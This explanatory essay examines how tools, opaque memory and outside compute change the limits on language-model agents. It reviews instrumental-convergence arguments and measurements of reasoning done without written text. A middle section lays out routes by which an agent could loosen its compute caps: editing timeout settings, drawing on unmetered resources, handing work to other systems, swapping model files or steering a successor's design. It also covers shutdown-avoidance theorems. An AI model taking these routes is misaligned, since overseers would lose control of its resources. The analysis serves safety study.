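A model that reads a limited number of tokens, such as 4,096, can receive only finitely many different inputs. By itself it is therefore equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. With an external memory, each pass can read a short prompt instead of an ever-growing text. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) demonstrated this with Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, without changing the model's weights.

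Schuurmans connected the model to a dictionary that stores values under names. The software repeats a short cycle:

1. It fetches the prompt stored under the name "op".
2. It fills in any stored values that the prompt refers to and sends the prompt to the model.
3. It searches the reply for assignments, such as a new value for a memory cell, and stores them.

One of these assignments stores the next prompt under "op", so the model's reply determines which prompt comes next. The program consists of 15 such prompts, one for each state of a small Turing machine that can simulate any other Turing machine. In state A, for example, the machine leaves the symbol it reads unchanged and moves right. It goes to state B if the symbol was 0 and stays in A if it was 1. The prompt for A contains both possible lines of assignments, and the model has to reply with the one that matches the symbol.

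With 15 states and two symbols, the model can face at most 30 situations, so Schuurmans could check them all and conclude that the simulation stays correct for any number of steps, provided the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt. The model contributes about 30 small decisions, and the rest of the computation comes from repetition and unlimited storage.

The software that parses the replies uses only simple text patterns, so that the computing power could not come from the parser. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) nevertheless treats these parsers as a weakness of the result, and it argues that a language model can be universal without an added memory. Its method lets the text grow beyond the window. But the machine that runs the model still has to store the text outside the window, which in effect gives the model an external memory.

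In *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?*, Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what properties of a tool matter for recurrent models, which carry a fixed-size internal state from token to token. If a tool has finite memory and a fixed set of commands and replies, a slightly larger model can do the same work without it. *k* more bits of internal state, plus a small constant, can replace a tool with *k* bits of memory. An unlimited tape makes even a small model Turing-complete, although its only commands are to read, write and move.

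To compare two strings of *n* bits without a tool, a model has to remember the whole first string while it reads the second, so it needs at least 2ⁿ internal states, or *n* bits of memory. With the tape, a single small model can compare strings of any length. Zubić and colleagues stress that this only moves the memory from the model to the tape.

The proofs assume an unlimited tape, but every real disk is finite. Strictly speaking, a real computer therefore belongs with the tools that only add bits, and no deployed agent is Turing-complete. A one-terabyte disk adds about eight trillion bits, which is far more than most tasks need, but a deployed agent's disk quota is still a fixed amount that somebody chose.

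### Tools under a token budget

Cui and colleagues note that if the software around a model can execute Python, the system is Turing-complete whatever transformer it contains. Turing-completeness therefore reveals very little about the model. A more informative question is what a model can do with a tool that it could not do without one in the same number of tokens. Lin and Xu (2025) give two theorems on this in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*.

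The first concerns a problem whose solution includes a random string of *m* bits that only the tool can supply. A model without the tool has to guess the string, so it is 2⁻ᵐ times as likely to produce the solution as the same model with the tool. For 256 bits, that factor is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. The proof is sound, but it is about access to information more than computation, since a tool that looked up a password would have the same effect. The random string is meant to represent a real hash function, but the algorithms for real hash functions are public, and a model could in principle work through them in writing.

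The other theorem bears more directly on compute limits. Lin and Xu count every token in the prompt, the model's output and the tool's input and output, and call a strategy feasible if some version of it fits within a budget of *B* tokens. Checking ten million numbers one by one in text takes at least ten million tokens. A program that does this in a loop takes a few dozen, and hardly more for a larger range. So for any budget, there is a problem size at which the program fits and the written calculation doesn't.

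The budget doesn't count the tool's running time, so the ten million checks use processor time instead of tokens. The program also stays short only if its data come from outside the context. In one of Lin and Xu's examples, a single line of code solves a system of 1,000 equations, which has a million coefficients. Reading or writing them would put the model over most token budgets, so they have to come from a file or another program.

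### How many steps each part can do

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a bound of 11,662 dependent steps per pass for Gemma 3 27B. As a rough comparison, a 3-gigahertz processor core completes three billion clock cycles a second, and a simple whole-number addition takes one cycle.

| Computation | Dependent steps |
|---|---|
| One forward pass of Gemma 3 27B | At most about 11,700 |
| A chain of thought of 10,000 tokens | At most about 1.2 × 10⁸ |
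| A chain that fills the model's 128,000-token window | At most about 1.5 × 10⁹ |
| One processor core for a second | About 3 × 10⁹ |
| One processor core for an hour | About 10¹³ |

By this count, a single core matches the 10,000-token chain in about 0.04 seconds and the full window in half a second. The model would have to write more than 900 million tokens to match an hour of computation on the core.

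These units are only roughly comparable. A step in the circuit may be a multiplication of two decimal numbers, which takes a processor several cycles. A program in a slow language like Python can spend a hundred cycles on one addition, which would raise the 0.04 seconds to about four. The figures for the model are also upper bounds, and most of the steps they count are rounds of addition. In the construction of Li and colleagues, each token computes only one gate, so 10,000 tokens would give 10,000 useful steps. A real chain of thought probably falls between 10⁴ and 10⁸ steps, which makes the core's advantage larger than the upper bounds imply.

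The comparison reverses for total work. At two operations per parameter, Gemma 3 27B performs about 54 billion operations per token, or 5.4 × 10¹⁴ for the chain. A core that did one operation per cycle would need 50 hours for that. The network does far more operations in parallel at each step, but the core completes far more steps in sequence. A tool call therefore helps most with calculations that need many sequential steps and little work in each.

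### What tools convert and what they leave alone

Tools largely replace architectural limits with environmental ones over a whole task, but not within a single pass. No tool call adds a layer, and the model must still produce each token of the call with the same number of layers. Over a whole task, writing alone already replaces the limit set by the layer count with a limit on the number of tokens, which is partly a configured limit. A program running on another machine can continue until it reaches a timeout or quota, or is shut off because of an unpaid bill.

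How far the claim holds depends on the part of the task.

| Part of the task | Does a tool take it over? | What limits it then |
|---|---|---|
| Long serial calculation | Yes | Processor time and timeouts |
| Exact arithmetic | Yes | Processor time and memory |
| Storage | Yes | Disk space and quotas |
| Choosing the program | No | The model's passes and its written reasoning |
| Judging the result | Only in part | The model's choice of checks |
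| Reading the result back | No | The context window |

A fast processor helps only after the model has recognized what kind of calculation a problem needs. The model can make this easier by writing a program that tries thousands of candidate solutions, but then it has to choose the candidates and the test they must pass. In a small experiment by Qiao and colleagues, software kept an exact copy of an arithmetic expression while a model picked the next operation and another call calculated the result. GLM4.5-air still failed on 60 of 1,300 expressions because it picked operations in the wrong order.

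Judging results is similar. A program may run for an hour and correctly answer the wrong question. The model can write tests for the computer to run, but a test catches only the mistakes it covers. More computing power also can't always settle whether a program is worth waiting for. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever finish, so a harness that runs arbitrary code needs a timer or some other cap.

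The tightest limit on a model that calls tools is how much of their output it can read back. A program can produce a billion numbers in seconds, but Gemma 3 27B's context window holds at most 128,000 tokens. Another program can condense the output, but the model then has to specify what to keep before it has processed most of the data.

### Where the AI system ends

Whether an agent's architecture still limits it also depends on what counts as the agent. Sheffield and colleagues don't count people or computers reached through tool calls as part of it, so a model that starts an hour-long script has the same opaque serial depth as one that doesn't. Notes in ordinary text, compaction into a text summary and text messages between agents don't increase the depth either.

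With opaque memory, by contrast, a system stores a network's internal numbers, feeds them into a later pass and stores the new result. No readable text interrupts the chain, so 1,000 such rounds have about 1,000 times the depth of one pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the number of layers, the width and the length of the text no longer bound the depth. They add that the number of calls or memory writes would still bound it, though probably at a level too high to offer any assurance. The architecture therefore sets no limit on the depth, but a harness that allowed only 1,000 writes would impose an environmental limit.

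For Gemma 3 27B, the choice of boundary changes the figure by a factor of about a billion:

| What counts as the system | Longest chain without readable text | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| The network, with text going in and out | About 11,700 steps | The architecture |
| The network with an opaque memory, used for 1,000 rounds | About 12 million steps | The number of rounds the harness allows |
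| The network and a computer that runs its script for an hour | About 10¹³ steps | Timeouts and quotas |

The last row assumes that the script prints nothing until it finishes. Sheffield and colleagues have a good reason to leave this case out, because they want to know how much reasoning a model can do without putting it into words. The script is text that an overseer can read and run again, and the steps of a sorting program are not the model's reasoning in any useful sense.

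Their boundary is harder to apply if the script runs another neural network. They count a swarm of communicating agents as one AI system, so the second network could be inside the boundary as a member of a swarm or outside it as part of a tool. But a boundary used for limiting computation has to include the computer, because it performs nearly all of the serial steps in this example.

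## The argument about which limits an agent can change

When most of an agent's computation runs in a script on another machine, timeouts and quotas limit the agent more than the number of layers in its model does. This matters for containing the agent only if it can change those timeouts and quotas through its own actions. Theories of agents with limited computing power differ on whether an agent can change its limits, largely because they put the limit in different places.

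### Fixed machines and embedded agents

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), divide an agent into an architecture and a program. The architecture is a fixed interpreter. At each time step, it runs the program on the current internal state and the latest observation for a limited number of instructions, then returns a new internal state and an action. If the program hasn't reached a decision by then, the action may be to do nothing.

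A behaviour is feasible on a machine if some program makes the machine produce it in time. Perfect chess is computable, because a program could search every line of play to the end, but no program on an ordinary computer can do that before it loses on time. Russell and Subramanian therefore look for the best program instead of the best behaviour:

*l*\* = the program *l* that maximizes *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*), out of all programs that machine *M* can run,

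where *V* is the average utility that the program achieves on *M* across a set of environments *E*. An agent with such a program is bounded-optimal. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs, and at least one of them has the best expected tournament score.

One of their numerical examples has three decision procedures that produce answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds respectively. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and the machine uses the best answer it has at that moment. If it runs the procedures in order, it holds the 0.2 answer from second 2 to second 7 and the 0.5 answer from then on, and the third procedure never finishes before the deadline. The expected value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no other order does better.

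A machine twice as fast could run the third procedure alone and finish in 3.5 seconds, for an expected value of 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455. Doubling the range of deadlines to 20 seconds gives the original machine the same expected value. In the theory, the agent can't make either change, whether to its architecture or to its environment. The machine is fixed by definition, and a deadline is a condition on the utility function, under which nothing the agent does after a certain time counts.

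Marcus Hutter's AIXItl, a theoretical agent described in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, has its limits written into the algorithm:

1. It searches all proofs up to a certain length and keeps every program that provably never overstates the reward it can expect.
2. It discards programs longer than *l* bits.
3. In each cycle it runs every remaining program for at most *t* steps. If a program hasn't answered by then, the algorithm stops it and rates it zero.
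4. It takes the action proposed by the program with the highest claimed reward.

AIXItl does at least as well, measured by claimed reward, as any program within these bounds that has a short enough proof. The bounds apply to each candidate program, while the agent as a whole needs time proportional to 2ˡ · *t* per cycle. If *l* is 100 bits, that is about 10³⁰ times *t*. The agent's actions can't affect *t* or *l*. Orseau and Ring (2012) point out in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that AIXItl as defined can't even predict a change to the device it runs on.

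Orseau and Ring remove the separation between agent and world in two steps. They first move the agent's code and memory into the environment, which can then rewrite them, while an ideal computer outside still runs the code. Then they let the environment run the code as well. The value of a history *h* becomes

*V*(*h*) = Σ *ρ*(*s* | *h*) · [*γ*ₜ *u*(*hs*) + *V*(*hs*)],

where the sum covers every possible next state *s*, *ρ* gives its probability, *u* is the utility of the extended history *hs*, and *γ*ₜ is the weight given to time *t*. The formula has no time limit, because the environment determines how much computation the agent gets. Only the length of the initial program needs a bound, and after the first step the program can grow as far as the environment permits.

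They illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state by simple rules. The agent is a patch of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Patterns drifting in from elsewhere may destroy the heart, so the best initial patch is one that learns to avoid them, and it may drift away from its original cells as it does so. The patch has no processor apart from the grid, so it can only gain computing capacity by using more of the grid.

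The layer count of a deployed model is then a fact about the world, just as a timeout is. Both are stored in files on a computer. Nobody can make a network with 61 layers compute more than 61 layers allow, but someone with access to the server can have it run a different network. Orseau and Ring's framework comes closest to the situation of real agents, but they admit that we know very little about *ρ*, the universe we live in, so the framework doesn't predict which limits an agent will change. It does suggest looking at which facts the agent's actions can affect and how soon.

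### The instrumental argument and its premises

Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument that agents would try to loosen their limits. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, he argues that more space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, so a sufficiently powerful system will try to acquire them. His example is a chess robot that breaks into other machines and copies itself in order to play better chess.

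Applied to computation, the argument needs four premises:

1. More computation would help the agent achieve its goal.
2. Some action open to the agent yields more computation.
3. The agent can find that action.
4. The action costs the agent less than the extra computation is worth to it.

An agent that always does what best serves its goal would then take the action, unless it had an even better one.

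In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved a version of this for resources in general. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions, and what the agent can do in each depends on the resources it assigns there. The agent picks the sequence of actions whose final state has the highest total utility. Some actions eventually return more resources than they use, such as building solar panels that produce more energy than it took to make them. They call a plan made of such actions a "cheap lunch".

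Let *u* be the best result the agent can achieve without resources from a certain region, and suppose the agent values nothing in the region for its own sake. If a cheap lunch there supplies the resources for a plan worth more than *u*, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. If the region's condition does matter to the agent, but by at most Δ*u*, the same conclusion holds when the plan is worth more than *u* + Δ*u*.

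For example, suppose an agent can score 60 points using only its own computer and 75 if it also uses an idle server. Suppose also that using the server yields at least as many resources as it uses up, and that the server's condition can change the agent's score by at most 10 points. Since 75 is more than 60 + 10, every optimal strategy uses the server. If the server's condition could change the score by 20 points, the theorem would not guarantee this.

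Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the theorems aren't mathematically difficult. Most of the argument is in the conditions, which already assume that the resources are useful, that an action yields them, and that the gain outweighs what the agent gives up to get it. The third premise isn't needed because the agent automatically picks the best of all feasible strategies. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare this ability to near-omniscience and leave agents with limited reasoning to future work.

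That gap matters more for computation than for most resources, because an agent that already knows the best strategy has little use for a faster processor. They suggest that perhaps only bounded agents would have reason to acquire computing power. Their model could represent it by letting an agent act only every hundredth turn until it obtains certain resources, but they consider this ad hoc.

Bounded optimality fills part of the gap by giving extra computation a definite value. With a known deadline, the best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. For the three procedures above, a deadline of 6 seconds gives a value of 0.5, and any deadline of 7 seconds or more gives 0.7. One more second is therefore worth 0.2 to an agent with 6 seconds and nothing to an agent with 10. So a generous cap makes the first premise false, and the agent has no reason to change the cap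 even if it easily could.

### Where the premises hold

The argument's second premise fails for a fixed forward pass. An agent acts through the tokens it produces, and each token exists only after the last layer has finished, so no action can add a layer to the pass that produced it. The next pass uses the same layers unless something has replaced the network.

| Premise | Layers of the network, during a run | Outside cap |
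|---|---|---|
| More computation would help | Often true | True if the cap stops useful work |
| An available action yields more | False in an ordinary deployment | Depends on the agent's permissions and what the meter covers |
| The agent can find the action | There is none to find | Depends on the agent's skill and what it can inspect |
| The cost is lower than the benefit | Does not arise | Depends on the effort, the risk of failure and what else the agent values |

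The words "in an ordinary deployment" are needed because some agents run on open-weight models whose files they can access. With administrator rights on the server, such an agent could replace the model file and restart the service. Its next pass would run through a different network, although a network with added layers would probably need more training to work well. A configured limit is easier to change. If an operator sets the number of loops through a block of layers in a settings file, an agent that can edit the file can make its later passes deeper.

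For an outside cap, all four premises can be true at once. Suppose a test suite needs 12 minutes, the harness stops it after 10, and the timeout is in a file that the agent can edit. Two more minutes would let the suite finish, one edit would provide them, the setting has an obvious name, and the edit takes a few tokens. If the harness reads its settings from another computer, the second premise is false for that edit, but it may still be true for other ways around the timeout.

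### Four forms of leverage

An agent can loosen a limit without changing its value. These methods differ in what the agent needs and what would stop it.

| Form of leverage | Example | What the agent needs | What would block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the cap's value | Editing a timeout from 10 minutes to 60 | Permission to write to the setting | Keeping the setting where the agent cannot write |
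| Using a resource the meter does not count | Moving work from tokens to processor time | A second resource that can do the same work | Metering that resource too |
| Substituting another system's computation | Sending part of the task to another model | Access to the other system | Restricting access, or one meter for both systems |
| Shaping a later model | Helping to choose a successor's number of layers | A part in research or training | Developers who check and decide the design themselves |

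Changing the value is the most direct of these. Omohundro expects a system to treat any barrier to self-improvement, such as operating-system protection around its code, as another problem to solve.

An agent can use resources that a cap doesn't count while the cap stays intact and correctly enforced. Lin and Xu's token budget, for example, doesn't count the running time of tools. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model treats a technology as a resource that lets the agent turn some resources into others. In these terms, an agent that can write and run programs has a technology for turning processor time into work that would otherwise take tokens, so a cap on tokens alone limits it much less than it would limit a model that can only write text.

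Substitution is similar, but the meter doesn't cover a system, such as a second machine, instead of a resource. Omohundro mentions "proxy agents", which carry out computations that a system can't do itself. The talk also mentions an interpreted layer, a program that runs on top of the fixed one and that the system can rewrite freely.

A proxy on another machine adds computation, while an interpreted layer only changes how the system uses the computation it has, because every instruction in the upper layer still runs on the machine below. The stored prompts in Schuurmans's experiment are an interpreted layer, and each step still required a forward pass. An agent that rewrites its own prompts can therefore change the program it runs, but this doesn't let it exceed a cap on the number of forward passes.

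### Later models and the claim that architecture is out of reach

An agent can target architectural limits directly only by influencing the design of a later model. A research agent might compare several designs and recommend 80 layers instead of 61, which by Sheffield and colleagues' formula would give the new model 31% more serial depth if nothing else changed. It might also recommend adding an opaque memory, which could increase the depth far more.

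AI developers already have their models write code and run experiments for later models, so this route exists. The share of research that AI systems do is a poor measure of their influence on the limits of later models. If the developers would have chosen 80 layers anyway, an agent that wrote all the training code had no effect on that limit. But if they adopt whichever design the agent reports as best, a single report may set the depth of the next model, even when people wrote the rest of the code. Measuring the agent's influence requires knowing how the design would have differed if the agent had reported something else.

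The agent that does the research gains nothing during its own run, because its network does not change. In Orseau and Ring's formula, the weights *γ*ₜ determine whether this matters. If all the weight falls on the next ten minutes, a deeper successor next year is worth nothing to the agent. If the agent has a goal that any system could fulfil at any time, such as proving a theorem, the successor may be worth a great deal. A running network in an ordinary deployment therefore cannot change its architectural limits, but a series of models can change them if earlier models help to design later ones.

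Omohundro thinks an agent would want a more capable successor, but warns that a modification that subtly changed the system's goals could do lasting damage by the system's own standards. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that this danger would usually be enough to deter the agent. People worry about advanced AI because capable systems may have any goals, almost any goal gives them reason to preserve themselves and gather resources, and nobody knows how to align them reliably. An AI that builds a more capable AI faces the same three problems.

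Copying a system's goal into a stronger successor doesn't necessarily protect the original system. Salib imagines a system that gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself. If it builds a stronger system with the same rule, the new one gets credit only for its own clips, so it has reason to eliminate the old one as a rival for materials. To avoid this, the two systems would have to share a single goal instead of holding separate copies.

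Much then depends on the order in which an AI gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the risk in doing so, and aligning the improved system. An AI might go ahead if it could improve itself before it recognized the risk, but it would hold back if it recognized the risk and couldn't solve alignment. Salib considers the second case more likely, because roughly human intelligence is enough to see the danger, while alignment remains hard even for people. Salib predicts that progress would pause at about that level if the decision were left to AIs.

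Salib's argument is about what an agent would choose for its own sake, but an agent can have leverage over a limit without making such a choice. An agent that improves its successor's design because developers assigned the work has changed the limit, whether or not it had a stake in the result. AI systems now contribute to their successors, but this is weak evidence against Salib because people decide that the work goes ahead.

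Salib's objection also applies unevenly to the four forms of leverage. A longer timeout or extra processor time doesn't change the agent's weights or goals, so it creates no rival. Handing work to a more capable agent does carry that risk. In one of Salib's examples, a paper clip system builds a stronger system to collect steel, and the stronger system starts dismantling the hardware the first one runs on. If Salib is right, a cautious agent would loosen outside caps more readily than it would help build a successor.

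### Caps that no action can reach

An agent has nothing to gain by acting against an outside cap if none of its available actions can affect that cap. Suppose a power supply shuts down at midnight and the agent has no connection to its controls and no access to another machine. The second premise is then false for the shutdown, just as it is for the number of layers. The argument depends on whether the agent's actions can affect the limit, and the limit's location inside or outside the model is only a rough guide to that.

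Omohundro replies that there are "a million ways to get around constraints" and calls the attempt to block them all hopeless. He offers this in the talk as a judgment about very powerful systems, without a proof, and an agent can have a reason to look for a way around a barrier even if none exists. Benson-Tilsen and Soares support the narrower claim that ruling out an agent taking resources from a region it doesn't care about would require checking that no possible plan in that region is a "cheap lunch". For a compute cap, a designer would have to check the cap's setting and every resource and other system the agent can reach.

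*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that a case for serious risk from AI has to identify threats that people can't easily fix, and that some of the theorems describe threats with simple technical remedies. An editable timeout is easy to fix because someone can move the file, but uncounted resources are harder because the designer first has to notice them.

An agent may also search for a way around a cap even when there isn't one, since it doesn't know in advance which actions exist. If it puts the chance of success at 1% and the gain at 15 points, searching is worthwhile as long as it lowers the agent's score by less than 0.15 points. Making a cap impossible to get around therefore doesn't prevent attempts unless the agent has good reason to believe that they would fail.

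### From useful to pursued

The argument also assumes that an agent does whatever serves its goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes between something helping an agent reach its goals and the agent being likely to pursue it. Writers on the subject often conflate the two. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't necessarily rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other things. Thorstad adds in passing that it may not be obvious that AI systems have and optimize goals.

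Thorstad's main target is a much stronger claim, that AI agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Editing a timeout takes far less power, so an agent with only slightly misplaced priorities might do it. But even if more time would be useful, the agent may not pursue it. It could value its instructions, or the wishes of whoever set the timeout, more than the extra minutes. In the terms of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, Δ*u* would then be larger than the gain.

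Some theorists have tried to close the gap without assuming a particular goal. As Thorstad explains, Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) considered every way of rearranging an agent's rewards among the possible states of the world. They proved that at least as many arrangements favour moves that keep more options open as favour moves that keep fewer. Shutdown leaves no further options, so most arrangements favour avoiding it. A timeout that ends a run also seems to leave no further options.

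Thorstad answers with an example called Dreamland, in which the modeller replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states. The agent counts sheep in each of these states and can never leave the network. By the same theorem, most arrangements of rewards now favour entering Dreamland. If a sensible agent would treat all those states as roughly equivalent to shutdown, then counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour. Rearranging the rewards also reveals little about an agent that was trained towards one particular arrangement.

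To support the claim that language models don't pursue a stated goal regardless of the harm, Thorstad told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, the model refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognize a bad plan when someone described it. Records of agents at work are better evidence of what an agent will do when it hits a timeout fifty steps into a programming task. The plan there looks harmless and nobody asks about it, so GPT-4o's refusal is weak evidence of how an agent would act in that case.

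Tarsney (2025) concludes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the claim about power contains some truth but may have little predictive use. The same seems true for compute caps. The four premises describe when getting past a cap would benefit an agent, but not how often a given model will do it.

However, a model needn't maximize anything to behave as the argument predicts. If training rewards a model for passing tests, and some tests pass only after the model raises a timeout, training would strengthen a habit of raising timeouts, like that of a programmer who doubles a timeout without thinking when a slow test fails. The habit might then appear in any situation that resembles training, even when the timeout was meant to limit the agent. So the premises are useful for finding where training could reward such a habit, even if the agent isn't a maximizer.

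### When a tight architecture raises the stakes outside

The two kinds of limit also interact, because a model's architecture affects how much it gains from outside computation. Suppose a task requires a billion additions, each depending on the previous result. A model that wrote one token per addition would fill Gemma 3 27B's context window about 7,800 times. A 3-gigahertz processor core could do the additions in about a third of a second. Raising the model's cap on processor time from a tenth of a second to one second would therefore let it finish the task. A hypothetical network deep enough to do all the additions in one pass would gain nothing from the change.

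Relaxing other architectural limits has the opposite effect and makes outside computation more valuable to the model. For example, a model that can't write a correct program gets no benefit from an hour of processor time, but a more capable one could. The effect depends on whether the outside computer can replace what the network lacks.

Of the limits built into a model, serial depth is the one an agent can best make up for with outside compute. If a developer keeps a network shallow so that long reasoning has to pass through readable text, the agent also has more to gain from a longer timeout or a second machine.

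## Measurements of what models do without writing their reasoning

How much an agent gains from outside computation depends partly on what its network can already do in its own layers. Opaque serial depth, the longest chain of steps without readable text in between, puts an upper bound on what the layers can do, but it doesn't predict which questions a model will get right if it has to answer at once. Researchers measure that directly by preventing the model from writing anything before its answer, then describe the questions it can handle by how long people take to answer them.

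### Answering at once

In December 2025, Greenblatt tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 fairly easy math competition problems (*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*). The prompt showed ten solved examples and asked for only a number. Greenblatt also began the reply with "Answer:" so that the model had to continue with the number. The model got 45% right, compared with about 91% when it could reason first.

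Stating the problem five times in the prompt raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%. With the repetition, it solved about half of the problems that would take a strong high-school student three to four minutes, which puts its limit on this kind of mathematics at about 3.5 minutes. One problem it solved was to count the ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs, which is 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105. It did not correctly count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11, of which there are eight.

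The results depend heavily on the choice of problems. On better-known competition sets, Opus 4.5 solved 80 to 90% of problems immediately and did as well on the hard ones as on the easy ones. Greenblatt took this as a sign that the model had memorized the problems and used more obscure ones instead.

Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, extended this work with a larger team to 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026). Their 43 benchmarks cover mathematics, programming, factual knowledge, tool use and questions relevant to safety. For each model they fitted a logistic curve, which can be written as

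success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*T*)ᵇ),

where *t* is the time a person needs for a question and *b* sets how steeply success falls as questions get longer. *T* is the model's time horizon, the length of question it gets right half the time. If *T* is 3 minutes and *b* is 1, for example, the model solves 20% of 12-minute questions.

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes. Across the models, the horizon doubled every 373 days (95% interval: 167 to 691 days), so it may be growing by a factor of 1.4 to 4.6 a year. Extending the trend gives about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

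Models that are allowed to write out their reasoning have improved faster. An earlier study by Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 182 days on software tasks. That is growth of about 16 times in two years, compared with about four times without written reasoning. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough. Ward and colleagues note that the two trends separate after GPT-4 and attribute most of the progress since then to reasoning in text.

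Even the slower trend is much faster than the growth in serial depth. Sheffield and colleagues found that open-weight models have hardly become deeper since GPT-4, so most of the increase in what models can do without writing their reasoning probably comes from better use of a similar number of layers. A fixed architecture limits the length of a calculation, but a later model with the same depth can still answer harder questions.

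### How far to trust the human times

The accuracy of a figure like "3 minutes" depends on how long people would need to answer the questions, and for many of the questions nobody has measured that. Ward and colleagues used measured times for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to estimate the rest after showing it questions with known times. Greenblatt's times are all estimates from Opus 4.5, which was also the model being tested.

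If every one of these estimates were twice the true time, GPT-5.5's horizon would be 1.5 minutes instead of 3, but the horizon across models would still double every 373 days. The trend would change too if the estimates were off by a larger factor for longer questions. For example, if the estimate quadrupled whenever the true time doubled, the true horizon would double only every 746 days.

Ward and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the questions that had measured times. The horizon's doubling time was 349 days, close to the original figure, but the interval widened to between 166 days and 1,883 days (about five years).

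They also tried a scale that doesn't depend on human times. They had OpenAI's o3-mini, an older reasoning model, attempt each question eight times and recorded the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt. GPT-5.5 could immediately answer about half of the questions that took o3-mini 1,500 tokens. This horizon doubled every 437 days (interval 341 to 571). The scale has its own bias because it excludes questions o3-mini never solved, but it supports a doubling time of somewhat over a year.

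So the growth rate is better supported than the 3-minute figure. Greenblatt's 3.5 minutes is also based on different people. It refers to students who had qualified for a selective mathematics competition, while Ward and colleagues used the average time for a person with a calculator, pencil and paper. Nearly all the questions behind their headline trend take people less than half an hour, so the 25-minute forecast is near the top of the range they measured.

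### Models that reason anyway

The test assumes that the model isn't reasoning in text, which is becoming harder to ensure. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) reports that models often write out reasoning even when the prompt asks for only the final answer. Their scores for "direct" answers then include the benefit of some written reasoning, which makes the gain from writing look smaller than it is. Some flagship models no longer let users switch reasoning off. An evaluator can begin the reply for the model, as Greenblatt did, or cut it short, but either method may change how the model answers. Ward and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound partly because a forced short answer is unusual for a model trained to reason.

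*PetriBench* (2026) tests models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model than GPT-5.5, on questions about systems that move from state to state. It reports accuracy rather than a time horizon. With internal reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell close to the benchmark's baseline, and most of the gap between its accuracy on easy and hard questions disappeared.

The model could still write in its visible reply, so the result is a poor measure of what the network does in one pass. Some of its explanations were as long as its usual reasoning or longer, but they didn't make it more accurate. It often gave the number of states in a system without working it out. The lack of improvement fits the earlier finding by Li and colleagues that extra tokens help only if they contain useful intermediate results.

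### What meaningless text adds

A model can do more computation before its answer, without writing any reasoning, by processing filler tokens. These are text unrelated to the question, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300. The network runs all its layers on each filler token, and those layers can work on part of the question. Attention then makes the results available to later positions.

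Filler dots add parallel work but no serial work. A result from layer 20 at one position is available only to layers above 20 at later positions. A chain of dependent steps can pass through many filler positions, but it moves up at least one layer each time and ends at the top. Written reasoning avoids this limit because the chosen word goes back in at the bottom layer. A dot is the same whatever the network has computed, so it carries no result back to the bottom.

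*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) introduces a task suited to parallel computation. The model gets a list of items, each made of a few digits, and has to determine whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit position, ignoring carries. A list of 12 items has 66 pairs, which can all be processed at the same time. Each filler position can add up one pair, the next layer can look for a third item that completes it, and the answer position can check whether any pair succeeded.

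A four-layer transformer learned to do this perfectly with filler and failed without it, even after five times as many training steps. It learned to use the dots from worked solutions that split every problem into the same independent parts, but not from solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results. Pfau and colleagues also explain that a transformer with polynomially many filler tokens can still solve only problems in TC⁰, so one would not expect filler to let it solve the five-cup problem.

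Pfau and colleagues cite tests in which two commercial models of the time, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler on ordinary question-answering and mathematics benchmarks, though they warned against assuming the same of larger models. Greenblatt's experiment supported that caution. Counting to 300 before the answer raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%, and 300 words of dummy Latin did equally well. The earliest model to benefit measurably from filler or repetition was Claude 3 Opus.

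The effect of filler varies between models. On a separate set of arithmetic expressions, filler raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 47% to 59% but lowered Gemini 3 Pro's from 53% to 32%. Repeating the problem ten times instead of adding filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy to 68%. Greenblatt estimates that a model that can use repeats gains about 30% in time horizon, and that the benefit of filler levels off at about the same point. The gains may come entirely from arithmetic, where a network can work on separate parts of an expression at the same time.

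For an agent with a token cap, filler (meaningless tokens) is a poor substitute for written reasoning. Three hundred filler tokens raised Opus 4.5's score by six percentage points, while written reasoning raised it by about 45. But filler in the prompt doesn't count towards a maximum output length, so that limit alone doesn't fix how much the network computes before it answers.

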